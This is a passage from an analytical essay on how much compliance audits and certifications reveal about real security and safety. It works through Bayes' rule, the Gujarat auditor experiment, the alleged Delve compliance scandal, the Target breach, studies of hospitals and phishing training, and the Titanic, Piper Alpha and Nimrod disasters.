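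Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate what a pass is worth. It needs three numbers. Let p be the probability, before the audit, that a control works, meaning that it has its intended effect on the harm. Let a be the share of working controls that pass, and b the share of non-working controls that pass. After a pass, the probability that the control works is:

P(works | pass) = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

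Suppose that 95 per cent of working controls pass, and that a customer thinks a control is as likely to work as not, so p is 50 per cent. The figures here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for SOC 2 or ISO 27001. If 80 per cent of non-working controls also pass, then out of 100 working and 100 non-working controls the auditor passes 95 and 80. Working controls make up about 54 per cent of these 175 passes, so the customer learns almost nothing from a pass. If only 20 per cent of non-working controls pass, working controls make up 95 of the 115 passes, or about 83 per cent.

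| Share of working controls that pass | Share of non-working controls that pass | Probability that the control works after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 83% | 6% |
| 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | Nobody fails |

The value of a pass depends mainly on how often bad controls fail the audit, a figure that audit firms do not usually publish. An auditor who passes everyone adds no information. A fail from a lenient auditor, however, is still quite informative. In the second row, 25 of the 200 controls fail and only five of those work, so a fail lowers the probability that a control works from 50 to 20 per cent.

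A long record of passes adds little to a single pass when the auditor looks at the same kind of evidence every year, as often happens. Five passes in a row from the lenient auditor would raise the probability to about 70 per cent if each audit tested the control independently. But if a useless approval log satisfied the auditor the first time, it will probably do so four more times, and the probability stays near 54 per cent.

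The third row describes cargo-cult compliance. The auditor is not lenient and rejects one control in twenty, perhaps for missing signatures. But working and non-working controls fail the audit at the same rate, because the auditor checks something that both produce, such as a complete approval log.

A bad control may pass an audit for two reasons. The auditor may see the problem and not report it, or the auditor's test may be unable to reveal it. Better incentives can fix only the first.

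### When the factory pays its inspector

The best evidence about auditors' incentives comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Each factory there had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure its emissions and report them to the regulator.

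The researchers randomly moved about half of 473 factories to a new system, while the rest went on choosing and paying their own auditors. In the new system, each factory got a randomly assigned auditor, whom a central fund paid a fixed fee. Independent engineers returned to a random selection of factories and repeated the measurements. In the second year, the assigned auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their reports were.

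Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the real emissions were higher. For particulates, a common air pollutant, they reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit, while the repeat measurements put the figure at 59 per cent. Out of 100 factories, then, 41 met the limit and 93 passed. Even if all seven failures were correct, only 41 of the 93 passes were correct. By Bayes' rule, a pass therefore raised the probability that a factory met the limit from 41 per cent to 44 per cent at most.

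Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest people. The more honest audits also led factories to cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, partly because a regulator received the reports and could punish the factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

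Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment cannot show exactly how much of the effect came from each. Pollution is also easier to audit than security. An engineer can take a second reading from the same chimney and compare it with a legal limit, but there is no such number for the quality of an access review.

The market for SOC 2 reports is much like the old Gujarat system, since here too the company picks and pays its examiner. Zeltser writes that auditors who work quickly and keep their clients happy win repeat business at the expense of rigour. *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, published in the Journal of Accountancy in February 2026, reported similar warnings from accountants who perform the examinations. They feared that software vendors' promises of faster and cheaper reports would harm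 quality and objectivity. The journal has also warned auditors about contracts with these vendors that limit an auditor's freedom to set the scope, obtain evidence or report deficiencies.

SOC 2 auditors face some checks, including professional standards and peer review, in which other accountants inspect a firm's work. The AICPA planned to start identifying upcoming reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work in June 2026 and to contact the reviewers early with guidance. Peer review only loosely resembles Gujarat's repeat measurements, because the reviewer examines the auditor's files and doesn't retest the client's systems. Zeltser knew of no firm that had faced disciplinary action for a lax SOC 2 examination. The AICPA is also consulting until mid-January on changes to the SOC 2 criteria, but new criteria wouldn't change who chooses and pays the auditor.

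### What safety auditors find

An auditor with every reason to be honest may still check the wrong things. In *Audit masquerade*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) studied reports of workplace safety audits and the corrective actions that followed. Most of the actions dealt with paperwork and the safety management system, such as a missing form or an outdated procedure, and few changed a physical hazard. The researchers concluded that the audits did more to reassure managers than to address serious safety problems.

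The study covers what auditors wrote down and did not measure accidents. Few findings about hazards could mean that a site had few hazards or that other inspections had already dealt with them. A form can also affect safety, for example if it tells a crew which pipe is under pressure. But if an audit mostly produces corrections to documents, a clean report mainly shows that the documents are in order.

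Rae, McDermid and colleagues (2014) named this kind of false comfort in *Probative Blindness*. The term refers to safety activity that increases people's confidence more than their knowledge of whether the system is safe. The activity may be competent and sincere. An analyst can spend months on a risk assessment, find nothing new, and leave everyone feeling that the system must be safe after so much work.

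People suffer from probative blindness when a pass raises their confidence more than Bayes' rule justifies. A customer who was 50 per cent sure of a control, and feels 90 per cent sure after the lenient auditor's pass, is 36 points more confident than the pass justifies. This can leave the customer worse off than having no audit, because someone who is only 50 per cent sure has a reason to keep a second backup.

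Probative blindness and cargo-cult compliance often occur together, but probative blindness is a mistaken belief about evidence, while cargo-cult compliance concerns a control that does not work. A company whose controls happen to be good can still be overconfident because of a poor audit.

### Delve and LiteLLM

Delve, a start-up from the Y Combinator investment programme, sold software to help companies obtain SOC 2 reports, ISO 27001 certificates and other evidence of compliance. By 19 March 2026 an anonymous writer had published a long post, *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026), alleging that the company produced fake evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for firms that approved them without proper checks, and skipped major requirements while telling clients that they were fully compliant. The post also alleges that Delve's "US-based auditors" were really certification mills in India.

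Five days later, on 24 March, malware that steals passwords and keys appeared in two releases of LiteLLM, a software package that lets programs use many AI models through one interface. TierZero, a software vendor, writes that the releases were available for three hours on PyPI, the public library of Python software, and that people download LiteLLM about 3.4 million times a day. LiteLLM had used Delve to obtain the SOC 2 and ISO 27001 badges displayed on its website.

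Some of this is established. LiteLLM was a Delve customer and advertised the certificates, and its software carried malware. Inc. reports that several other clients, including Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x, announced they were moving to competitors.

The forgery is an allegation, and Delve denies it. One of the accuser's main arguments is that the reports look alike. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, 493 of the 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, with the same typing error. Delve attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc. Templates could easily explain repeated wording and even a repeated error. They would be a weaker explanation for identical test results at companies with different systems, so the dispute depends on which parts of the reports match.

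WeMoral also reports that Delve's chief executive called the source a hacker, that Y Combinator later cut its ties with Delve, and that a class action followed. WeMoral treats the accusation as proven, so its account needs some caution. Neither the lawsuit nor Y Combinator's departure shows that anyone forged evidence.

If the allegations are true, Delve committed fraud rather than cargo-cult compliance. Its clients would be in a different position, since some may have believed they had controls that nobody had set up.

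The companies that accepted the reports come closer to cargo-cult compliance. Many organisations require a SOC 2 report from each supplier to avoid depending on one with poor security. An employee asks for the report, receives a PDF and ticks a box. If nobody reads the report, its contents cannot affect which supplier the organisation chooses. An auditor can confirm that the employee followed the rule, but the organisation is no safer for having the report.

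Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* lists questions that would make the review useful:

- Does the report cover the systems that the customer depends on?
- When did the auditor do the tests, and what has changed since?
- Who did the audit, and did they have a conflict of interest?
- Are the findings believable, or did dozens of organisations all report no incidents?

Someone who asked these questions might have noticed that reports looked alike, but only by comparing reports from several suppliers. A single well-made forgery would be much harder to detect. Mondaq suspects that practices like those alleged at Delve are not the norm, but admits that nobody can tell how common they are.

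The LiteLLM attack shows the limits of even an honest audit. *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM, an AI project hit by malware* (2026) notes that SOC 2 is supposed to cover a company's policies on the outside software it depends on, but malware can still get through. TierZero overstates the case when it writes that the certificates "were supposed to prevent exactly this". An auditor who sampled LiteLLM's records in the autumn could have found them all in order and learned nothing about an attack the following March. At the download rate TierZero gives, people would download the package about 425,000 times in three hours, although not every download would be an infected release.

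A company with genuine certificates can still release malware, so the infected versions do not prove that LiteLLM's certificates were false. Waiting a week before installing new releases was a more direct protection. It would have kept LiteLLM's users from installing either infected version, whatever the auditor had found.

### Why companies keep buying certificates

Companies mostly buy these reports because customers demand them. During New York's tech week in June 2026, Scytale, which sells compliance software, put up billboards and hired a truck with an LED screen. In *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing deals*, Constantin (2026) describes the message as a warning that a potential customer has just asked for a SOC 2 report and the start-up doesn't have one. An advertisement is poor evidence of how many deals fail this way, but Scytale evidently expected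 founders to worry more about losing sales than about attackers.

The customers' demand is reasonable up to a point. A bank cannot inspect a thousand suppliers, and a supplier cannot let every customer search its offices, so one examination that everybody can read saves a great deal of work. But Zeltser observes that as software made SOC 2 cheaper, many companies stopped trying to demonstrate a strong security programme and aimed to pass a yes-or-no check. Once nearly every supplier has a report, customers can no longer use it to tell which companies are careful.

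In a typical sale, nobody involved gains much from a strict audit. The supplier wants a clean report soon, the auditor wants to keep the client, and the buyer's purchasing department wants to sign the contract. The people whose data the supplier will hold would benefit from a strict audit, but they don't choose or pay the auditor.

The law can add to the demand for certificates. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a business a defence against some lawsuits after a data breach if it had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as ISO 27001 or one of NIST's. The Act doesn't require a certificate, but a certificate is convenient evidence of conformity. This defence can persuade a careless company to adopt basic protections. It also gives the company's lawyers a reason to care about conformity even where the engineers doubt that a control works.

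This protection is limited for companies that rely on someone else's report. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if certificates turn out to be flawed, the companies that relied on them may face liability and regulatory scrutiny. If courts and regulators do hold those companies responsible, buyers will have a stronger reason to read the reports.

Insurance also creates demand for audits, because insurers commonly ask applicants about their controls before offering a policy. An insurer has a better reason than most buyers to find out which controls reduce losses, since it pays when they fail. AIUC's business is based on this idea. But insurers need data on past losses to learn which controls work, and AI agents have not been in use long enough to provide much.

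The last reason is legitimacy, which Meyer and Rowan described in 1977. Michael Power, a professor of accounting, applied a similar argument to auditing in *The Audit Explosion* (1994). He saw audits spreading in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools, universities and environmental management. Auditors could not judge all this work directly, so they examined each organisation's own systems for controlling it, which Power called the "control of control". In response, organisations arranged their work to leave records for auditors. Power was interpreting British institutions rather than measuring them, but his account fits ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 well, since certification to either standard covers a management system.

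Power also noticed that when an audit fails, people rarely doubt auditing itself. They usually blame the particular auditor and ask for more or better audits. The clients who left Delve behaved this way and moved to other compliance platforms.

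## Whether compliant organisations suffer fewer breaches

Target, an American retailer, obtained a certificate of compliance with PCI DSS in September 2013. Attackers entered its network in November and over the following weeks stole about 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers. Staff of the US Senate's commerce committee reconstructed the attack, mostly from press reports and testimony, in *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). A kill chain is the series of steps an intruder must complete, and a defender who blocks any one of them stops the attack. Target had controls at several of these steps.

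| Control | What it did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Login for outside suppliers | Accepted a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor | The attackers entered the network |
| Barriers between parts of the network | Did not keep the intruders away from the tills | The attackers put software on the tills that copied card data |
| Antivirus software | Flagged suspicious activity in late November | Target did not stop the attack |
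| FireEye, a system that detects malware | Raised alerts on 30 November and 2 December | Staff in Bangalore told the security centre in Minneapolis, which did not act |
| Automatic deletion of malware, an option in FireEye | Nothing, because Target had switched it off | The malware stayed, and card data began to leave on 2 December |

FireEye raised its first alert before any card data had left the network, but the response failed. An assessor could have confirmed in September that the system was running and that somebody received its alerts, but that would not have shown how the security centre would handle one urgent alert among many routine ones.

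Defenders of PCI DSS can reply that Target was no longer compliant by November, or never had been. Verizon, which both assesses companies against the standard and investigates breaches, wrote in its 2015 *PCI Compliance Report* that none of the breached companies its investigators had examined in ten years was fully compliant at the time. But investigators search a breached company far more thoroughly than assessors search one that hasn't been breached, and most large companies would probably fail some requirement if searched that thoroughly. Without the same search of companies that had no breach, Verizon's finding cannot show that compliance protects anyone.

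The Target and LiteLLM cases show that an attack can succeed against a certified organisation. Finding out whether certification reduces breaches requires comparing many organisations, including ones that had no breach.

### More security technology, more breaches

The largest comparison comes from American hospitals, which must protect patient data by law but have a good deal of freedom in how they do it. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) combined records of breaches with a database of the technology each hospital used. The data covered 3,998 hospitals in 2005 and 5,882 in 2013, about 80 per cent of the country's total, and included 938 breaches over the nine years. The researchers measured investment in security by counting how many technologies a hospital had from a list that included firewalls, encryption, intrusion detection and fingerprint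 scanners.

They expected the benefit to depend on how a hospital adopted its technology. A "substantive" adopter builds it into daily work and trains staff to use it, while a "symbolic" adopter installs it mainly to satisfy regulators and the public. Symbolic adoption is closer to policy–practice decoupling than to cargo-cult compliance, because the adopter does not really use what it has bought.

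No database records which hospitals are symbolic adopters, so the researchers used a growth mixture model. This statistical method assumes that a population contains hidden groups, each with its own pattern over time, and estimates the groups from the data. For each group, the model has roughly this form:

log odds of a breach in year t = a + bS + (c + dS)t

S is the average number of security technologies a hospital had, and t is the number of years since 2005. b measures how strongly technology was associated with breaches at the start, and d measures how that association changed each year. If technology prevented breaches, b or d should be negative. In the table, p is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the true value were zero.

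| Estimate | All hospitals | "Substantive" group | "Symbolic" group |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, the link in 2005 | 0.34 (p < 0.01) | 0.38 (p < 0.01) | −0.12 (p = 0.52) |
| d, the yearly change in the link | 0.02 (p = 0.10) | 0.02 (p = 0.15) | 0.06 (p = 0.05) |

Across all hospitals, each additional technology was associated with about 40 per cent higher odds of a breach in 2005, and the link did not weaken afterwards. In the substantive group, more technology was also associated with more breaches at the start. The symbolic group showed no clear link at the start, but one grew over time. Angst and colleagues treat that growth as significant, although their appendix gives the p-value as 0.052, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. More technology was not associated with significantly fewer breaches in either group.

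At an average level of technology, the symbolic group's estimated probability of a breach in 2005 was only 0.3 percentage points higher than the substantive group's, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap grew to 9.2 points in 2009 and 37.8 points in 2013. The researchers conclude that symbolic adoption makes security spending less effective, and that careful adoption takes at least a year to bring benefits.

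The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the researchers used a model to sort hospitals into groups by their breach records, and a group selected for rising breaches will naturally have them. Nobody visited the hospitals to check whether staff in one group ignored their security systems while staff in the other used them.

The evidence for the names "symbolic" and "substantive" comes from a later test of whether a hospital's characteristics predicted its group. Of the researchers' seven predictions from institutional theory, the tradition that began with Meyer and Rowan, six were correct. Hospitals in the symbolic group tended to be older, smaller, for-profit and religious, to belong to smaller hospital chains, and to be slower to adopt new technology. The result for teaching hospitals was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, and they explained it afterwards.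 But an old, small hospital may suffer more breaches because it has outdated computers and little money, even if its staff take security seriously, and the characteristics fit that explanation about as well.

The symbolic group must also be small. Only 121 of the 5,882 hospitals, about 2 per cent, recorded a breach in 2013. If the symbolic group's probability of a breach was 37.8 points higher than the other group's, it can include at most about one hospital in eighteen, or the overall rate would be higher than 2 per cent. The study's main comparison therefore depends on a small set of hospitals with unusual records.

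The way the researchers counted breaches could have helped create that set. When a hospital chain reported a breach, they counted one at every hospital in the chain, because most chains keep a shared index of patients. A single lapse at a head office could therefore be counted as dozens of breaches. The yearly total jumped from nine in 2005 to 202 in 2006 and fell to 37 in 2007, which is what a few breaches at large chains would produce.

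### Why the link might run backwards

Firewalls are unlikely to cause breaches, so something else probably explains at least part of the link between security technology and breaches. Hospital size may be one factor, since larger hospitals had more security technology and more breaches. The researchers used size only to predict a hospital's group and did not adjust for it in the equation for breaches. Detection may also contribute, because a hospital with intrusion detection will notice break-ins that a hospital without it would miss. Angst and colleagues cite an estimate that organisations discover only one breach in ten. They also suggest that hospitals which advertise their defences attract hackers who want to boast of beating them.

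Breaches can also lead organisations to buy technology. Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues surveyed 40 security professionals in American government, health care, education, finance and other services for *Above and Beyond* (2022). Twenty-one mentioned, without being asked about breaches, that past incidents had led their organisations to add security measures. One health-care manager's organisation had the antivirus software its standard required, suffered a breach, and then bought a more advanced detection system. A researcher who counted its technologies afterwards would find that a well-equipped organisation had been breached, even though it bought the detection system after the breach.

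Angst and colleagues checked whether breaches drove technology purchases by comparing each year's technology with breaches in later years, and each year's breaches with later technology. The results hardly changed between the two comparisons. Because a cause should come before its effect, this counts against both the idea that breaches simply drove purchases and the idea that technology caused breaches. The pattern fits better with some lasting difference between hospitals, such as size, that affects both.

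Other researchers have found the opposite result. Angst and colleagues cite work by Kwon and Johnson (2013, 2014) in which hospitals with more security resources had fewer incidents. Kwon and Johnson did not count a breach at a hospital chain as a breach at every member hospital, and they identified 234 breached hospitals for 2005 to 2010, compared with 515 identified by Angst and colleagues. They also separated security bought before an incident from security bought in response to one, and found that early investment was associated with fewer failures. The association was weaker where outside pressure had prompted the investment. This is some of the best evidence that controls help, and it suggests that a control helps less when an organisation adopts it because it has to. But hospitals that invest early without pressure are probably better run in other ways too, which could explain part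 of both results.

Comparing compliant organisations with the rest is also difficult because those with few breaches may owe their record to measures their standards don't require. In the survey, 37 of the 40 professionals said their organisations had added measures beyond what they believed their standards required, most often multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Only ten thought compliance protected them from most threats, while 23 thought it did not and seven were unsure. Even among those ten, seven had added measures.

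These are the opinions of people who chose to answer a survey about going beyond compliance. Stevens and colleagues also could not always check whether a measure went beyond the standard. Some respondents may have blamed a standard for their own organisation's failure, or listed a measure that the standard already required. One respondent said that organisations often implement even the basic controls badly. Still, the survey shows why researchers cannot assume that "compliant" means the same thing in every organisation.

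### What a clean audit predicts

Audit results offer a more direct comparison than counts of technology. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed American companies to report whether their controls over financial reporting work. Managers give their own assessment under section 302, and outside auditors assess the controls under section 404. Westland (2018), in *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches*, asked whether these reports could predict breaches, since a large breach can hurt investors as much as an accounting error. He put the cost of Target's breach at $162 million by the time he wrote.

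Westland matched the reports of 3,398 listed companies with 213 breaches at 184 of them between 2005 and 2015. In his summary, he writes that auditors had found controls ineffective in 100 per cent of payment-card breaches and about 33 per cent of breaches by insiders, but effective in 88 per cent of breaches involving portable devices such as laptops.

These percentages appear to be misread regression coefficients. The matching figures in his regressions estimate how the chance of a breach changes with an auditor's opinion, not the share of cases. Only the payment-card result is statistically significant, and the dataset contains just 12 payment-card breaches. In that regression, an auditor's approval was associated with fewer card breaches and a manager's approval with more, by almost exactly the same amount. The two cancel out where managers and auditors agreed, so the result must come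 from the few companies where they disagreed.

Westland also estimates that breaches are 8.5 per cent more frequent at companies with an adverse auditor's opinion. This estimate could easily be due to chance, and the relationship is reversed in one of his tables, where companies with effective controls have a shorter time until their next breach. The model explains less than 1 per cent of the variation between companies, although he treats the figure as two-thirds in the text. His test of whether weak controls caused breaches, or breaches led auditors to find weak controls, was inconclusive.

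The audit opinions contained almost no information about hacking, the most common type of breach in the collection. These audits concern a company's accounts. A thief can copy a million customer records without altering the accounts, so an auditor can properly approve the controls over the accounts even if those records are poorly protected. A customer who takes the approval as a sign of good security has misunderstood what the controls are for.

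The opinions had also become nearly uniform, and so less useful. Auditors gave adverse opinions on 16.9 per cent of companies in 2004 but only about 2 per cent by 2009. Westland allows that controls may have improved or that companies may have learned how to satisfy auditors. The outside auditors' opinions were still more informative than the managers' reports. In earlier research that Westland cites, 90 per cent of companies whose controls failed the outside audit had reported at the same time that their controls were effective.

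Breaches are rare and companies hide many of them, so some researchers look for weaknesses instead. In *“Belt and suspenders” or “just red tape”?*, Mandal, Ami and colleagues compared 11 phone apps certified by ioXt, an industry alliance with its own security standard, with 11 comparable apps without a certificate. All of the apps control household devices such as cameras. The researchers read the code by hand, looking for ten common mistakes in the use of encryption.

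Mandal and colleagues found 35 flaws in nine of the 11 certified apps, and 22 flaws in eight of the 11 uncertified ones. For most types of mistake, the rates were similar. In some certified apps, the flaws could let an attacker intercept the user's password and take over the account. One app, Tuya, concealed its use of weak encryption that can leave patterns in the data visible. Its code contained the name of a stronger method, then changed the letters one by one into the name of the weak one. The researchers believe a developer wrote this to get past security checks.

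The study covered only 22 apps, too few to show that certification makes apps worse or to rule out that it helps a little. Self-selection could also bias the comparison in either direction. Certification would look better than it is if careful developers were more likely to seek it, and worse if developers tended to seek it for complicated apps, which control many devices and contain more code in which to make mistakes. The researchers also looked for a particular kind of flaw, so the certified apps may have been better in other respects.

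But the study does show that certified apps can have serious flaws of a familiar kind. The researchers could not establish that the apps broke the ioXt standard, because it left much to the tester's judgement and required some protections only "where possible". The apps could therefore be both compliant and insecure. In a survey of 173 people who used such devices, most trusted certified apps to be secure, and examples of certification failing did not change their minds.

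### Fewer insurance claims in Britain

The most favourable figure for certification comes from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that began in 2014. The government, citing insurance data, says that organisations with the scheme's controls make 92 per cent fewer claims on cyber insurance than those without. The scheme requires five basic kinds of control: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, limits on who can access what, and protection against malware. An assessor checks a company's answers to a questionnaire for the basic certificate, and also tests its computers for Cyber Essentials Plus.

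An insurance claim is a better measure than an opinion or a count of technologies, because it records a loss that somebody wanted to recover. It is also clear how the controls would work. Many criminals scan the internet for any computer with a known fault, and installing updates promptly removes the faults they would use, which a rule about password changes does not do.

Self-selection could still explain much of the difference. Companies that apply for a certificate are probably more careful than those that don't, and might have made few claims without it. Size could also matter if the certified companies are smaller and have less to steal. Small British organisations can receive insurance with the certificate. If the comparison includes those policies, some holders may never claim because they forget they are insured. The government also has an interest in promoting its own scheme.

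A difference of 92 per cent is still large. If the controls did nothing, other differences between the organisations would have to make the certified ones about twelve times less likely to claim. Selection effects of that size are possible but would be unusual, so it is reasonable to think that the controls prevent some losses, although the headline figure is not enough to work out how many. An insurer could narrow the range by comparing companies of the same size and industry, or by following the same companies before and after certification.

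### A trial of phishing training

Random assignment prevents self-selection, because chance decides who gets the control. Researchers have randomly assigned one of the most widely required controls, which is training staff to recognise phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away passwords). American law requires health-care organisations to train their staff in security, and PCI DSS also requires training.

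*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. The researchers sent ten simulated phishing messages. They randomly assigned employees either to groups that received a training page after clicking the link in a message or to a control group that received no training, and compared how often each group fell for later messages.

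Trained employees failed phishing tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Most people spent a minute or less on the training page, and many closed it immediately. The subject of the message mattered far more than the training. Fewer than 2 per cent of recipients clicked on a message about resetting an email password, while about 30 per cent clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy.

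The researchers also found that employees who had recently completed the mandatory yearly security course were no better at spotting the messages than those who had taken it many months before. This comparison was not randomised, but there is little reason to think that more gullible employees took the course at a particular time of year.

Another result from the same trial shows how self-selection can mislead. Employees who finished an interactive version of the training were 19 per cent less likely to fail later, but they chose whether to finish, and people who complete a security exercise may also read their emails more carefully. A training company could truthfully advertise the 19 per cent figure, even though the randomised comparison, which counts everyone who received the training, is much less favourable.

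A hospital that assigns this phishing training to all its staff and records their attendance would satisfy an auditor but gain very little protection. Its managers could not easily have known this before the trial, so the training is a good example of how cargo-cult compliance can arise without carelessness. The trial covered one employer and measured clicks on harmless messages, so better training might do more elsewhere, and even a small reduction in clicks may be worth having if it costs little. The trial did not test whether filters or stronger logins would work better.

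### What the evidence can say about cause

Target and the certified apps show that a certificate does not guarantee security, but they do not establish the average effect of compliance on breaches. The hospital studies disagree even about the direction of that effect. Because no study described here assigned certificates or whole compliance programmes at random, each favourable result could partly reflect the kind of organisation that chooses to protect itself. The unfavourable results do not show that compliance does nothing either, since large organisations and those with good detection will report more breaches even if their controls prevent many.

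Because breaches are rare, a proper trial would have to be very large. If 2 per cent of organisations report a breach each year, as the hospitals did in 2013, and a certificate halves that rate, a researcher would need about 2,300 organisations with the certificate and 2,300 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference in one year at the usual level of significance. A smaller effect would require many more. If certification also led organisations to discover more of their breaches, the trial could miss a real benefit. Trials of single controls are much more practical when the outcome happens often, such as a click on a phishing message, and researchers can measure it in the same way for everyone.

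## The same failure in shipping, oil, aviation and surgery

Physical accidents leave a better public record than security breaches do. After a ship sinks or an aircraft explodes, a public inquiry can question the people involved, read their paperwork and work out which safeguard failed. Hospitals treat enough patients to compare deaths and infections before and after a new procedure.

### The Titanic's lifeboats

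When the Titanic sank in April 1912, it had more lifeboat places than the law required. The Board of Trade, which regulated British shipping, set the minimum by a ship's tonnage. Its table ended at "10,000 and upwards", and the Titanic measured 46,328 tons.

*Board of Trade's Administration*, part of Lord Mersey's report for the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry into the Titanic disaster, explains how the required lifeboat capacity was calculated. Every ship in the top class needed at least 16 boats with a total capacity of 5,500 cubic feet. If these could not hold everyone on an emigrant ship, the owners had to add three-quarters as much again in boats or rafts, for a total of 9,625 cubic feet. At ten cubic feet a person, that was enough for 962 people.

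| | People |
|---|---|
| Places the rules required | 962 |
| Places the Titanic carried | 1,178 |
| People on board when it sank | 2,201 |
| People it could lawfully carry | 3,547 |

The owners exceeded the requirement by 216 places and were still 1,023 short for the people on board. Stricter enforcement would have changed nothing.

The written requirement no longer matched the control objective. In 1887 a House of Commons committee wanted the law to make passenger ships carry the boats and other equipment that would best protect everyone on board in moderate weather. The table that the Board issued in 1894 set requirements by a ship's tonnage instead of the number of people aboard. The largest emigrant steamer then afloat, the Lucania, measured 12,952 tons, so nobody saw a need to extend the table. It stayed the same as ships grew to more than three times that size.

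Sir Alfred Chalmers, the Board's nautical adviser from 1896 to 1911, told the inquiry that he had considered the rule closely from time to time. He said that Atlantic travel had an excellent safety record, newer ships were stronger, ships had wireless, and agreed routes reduced the risk of ice and collisions. He thought that a crew could not quickly launch more than about 16 boats and some supplementary ones, and that extra boats would need extra sailors with nothing else to do. Many owners already carried more boats than the rules required, which he saw as another reason to leave the rules alone.

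Mersey saw merit in this but did not think it justified the delay. He thought the owners' extra boats instead showed that the owners knew the official scale was too low. The safety record was also a weak argument, because years without a sinking could not show whether the boats would be adequate if a ship sank.

The Board had begun to reconsider by February 1911, after questions in Parliament. Its principal ship surveyor proposed a scale that would have given the Titanic about 2,490 lifeboat places, enough for everyone on board in April 1912 but not for a full ship. He also proposed a discount for ships with efficient watertight compartments, which could have cut the figure to 1,750. An advisory committee reported in July 1911, but the old table was still in force when the Titanic sailed.

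*Points in the Findings*, a newspaper summary of the inquiry, put the number of survivors at 711, so more than 450 lifeboat places went unused. Chalmers's doubts about launching and manning the boats therefore had some basis, and more boats would not have saved everyone. Mersey recommended that the law require lifeboat places for everyone on board, based on the number of people instead of tonnage and regardless of the ship's watertight compartments.

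### Permits on Piper Alpha

In July 1988, explosions and fire killed 167 people on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. Its operator, Occidental, had a permit-to-work system to prevent one crew from starting equipment that another crew had taken apart. A supervisor had to issue a written permit before anyone repaired a machine, and staff had to sign off the permit before the machine ran again.

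Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the inquiry and published *The Public Inquiry into the Piper Alpha Disaster* in 1990. Most of the platform had collapsed into the sea, so he had to infer the cause. He concluded that fitters had removed a safety valve from a pump's pipework during the day. They could not put it back by evening, so they covered the opening with a metal plate too loosely fitted to hold pressure. When the other pump stopped that night, the operators started this one without knowing that its valve was missing. Gas escaped around the plate and exploded.

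A permit for the valve existed, but the operators did not learn about the valve from it. They knew about a separate permit to overhaul the same pump, but that overhaul had not started, and nothing connected the two permits. Nobody mentioned the valve at the shift handover. Staff kept permits for unfinished work in the safety office, where the people in the control room would not see them. Cullen found that staff often departed from the written procedure. For example, supervisors signed permits without inspecting the equipment, and fitters left permits on a desk at the end of a shift instead of discussing the work.

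Occidental's safety staff monitored the permits and the company audited the system, but managers heard of no serious problem and assumed there was none. A government inspector visited in June 1988, partly to follow up a death the previous year that had also exposed faults in permits and handovers. He was satisfied that Occidental had learned its lesson. Cullen thought the official inspections were too superficial to test whether the platform was safe.

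Piper Alpha was mainly a case of policy–practice decoupling, because the written procedure would probably have prevented the accident if staff had followed it. The audits were closer to cargo-cult compliance, because people carried them out but could not learn from them what happened to a permit at the end of a shift. Allford's *The process safety audit* recounts that investigators made a similar criticism of audits carried out before the Texas City and Buncefield disasters of 2005, saying that the auditors checked that safety systems existed but not that they worked.

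At least one earlier audit had found a real danger. The platform's fire pumps drew in seawater and could injure a diver near the intakes, so the crew switched them to manual. HSM's *Why safety audits fail*, which relies on a company that sells audit software, reports that a 1983 audit recommended leaving them on automatic unless divers were within five metres. Occidental did not adopt the recommendation. The pumps were on manual on the night of the fire, and nobody could reach the controls to start them.

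Cullen recommended that operators lock and tag the valves that isolate equipment under repair. A lock on the pump's valves would have stopped the night shift even if they never saw the permit. He also recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case.

### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) gives the example of an insulin pump. The main claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The engineers first define the pump, routine use and "adequately safe", which here means reducing the risk from every hazard as far as is reasonably practicable. They then make a separate claim for each hazard: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. They divide these into smaller claims until evidence, such as a test result,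 can support each one directly.

A safety case should be a good defence against cargo-cult compliance, because the engineers have to write down why each control works. Regulators and standards now require safety cases in several industries, including rail, nuclear power and defence, and AI developers have begun to write them too. But a team can produce a safety case without thinking through why its controls work.

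On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a very hot pipe. Design changes between about 1969 and 1989 had put the fuel and the pipe close together in a bay with no fire suppression system.

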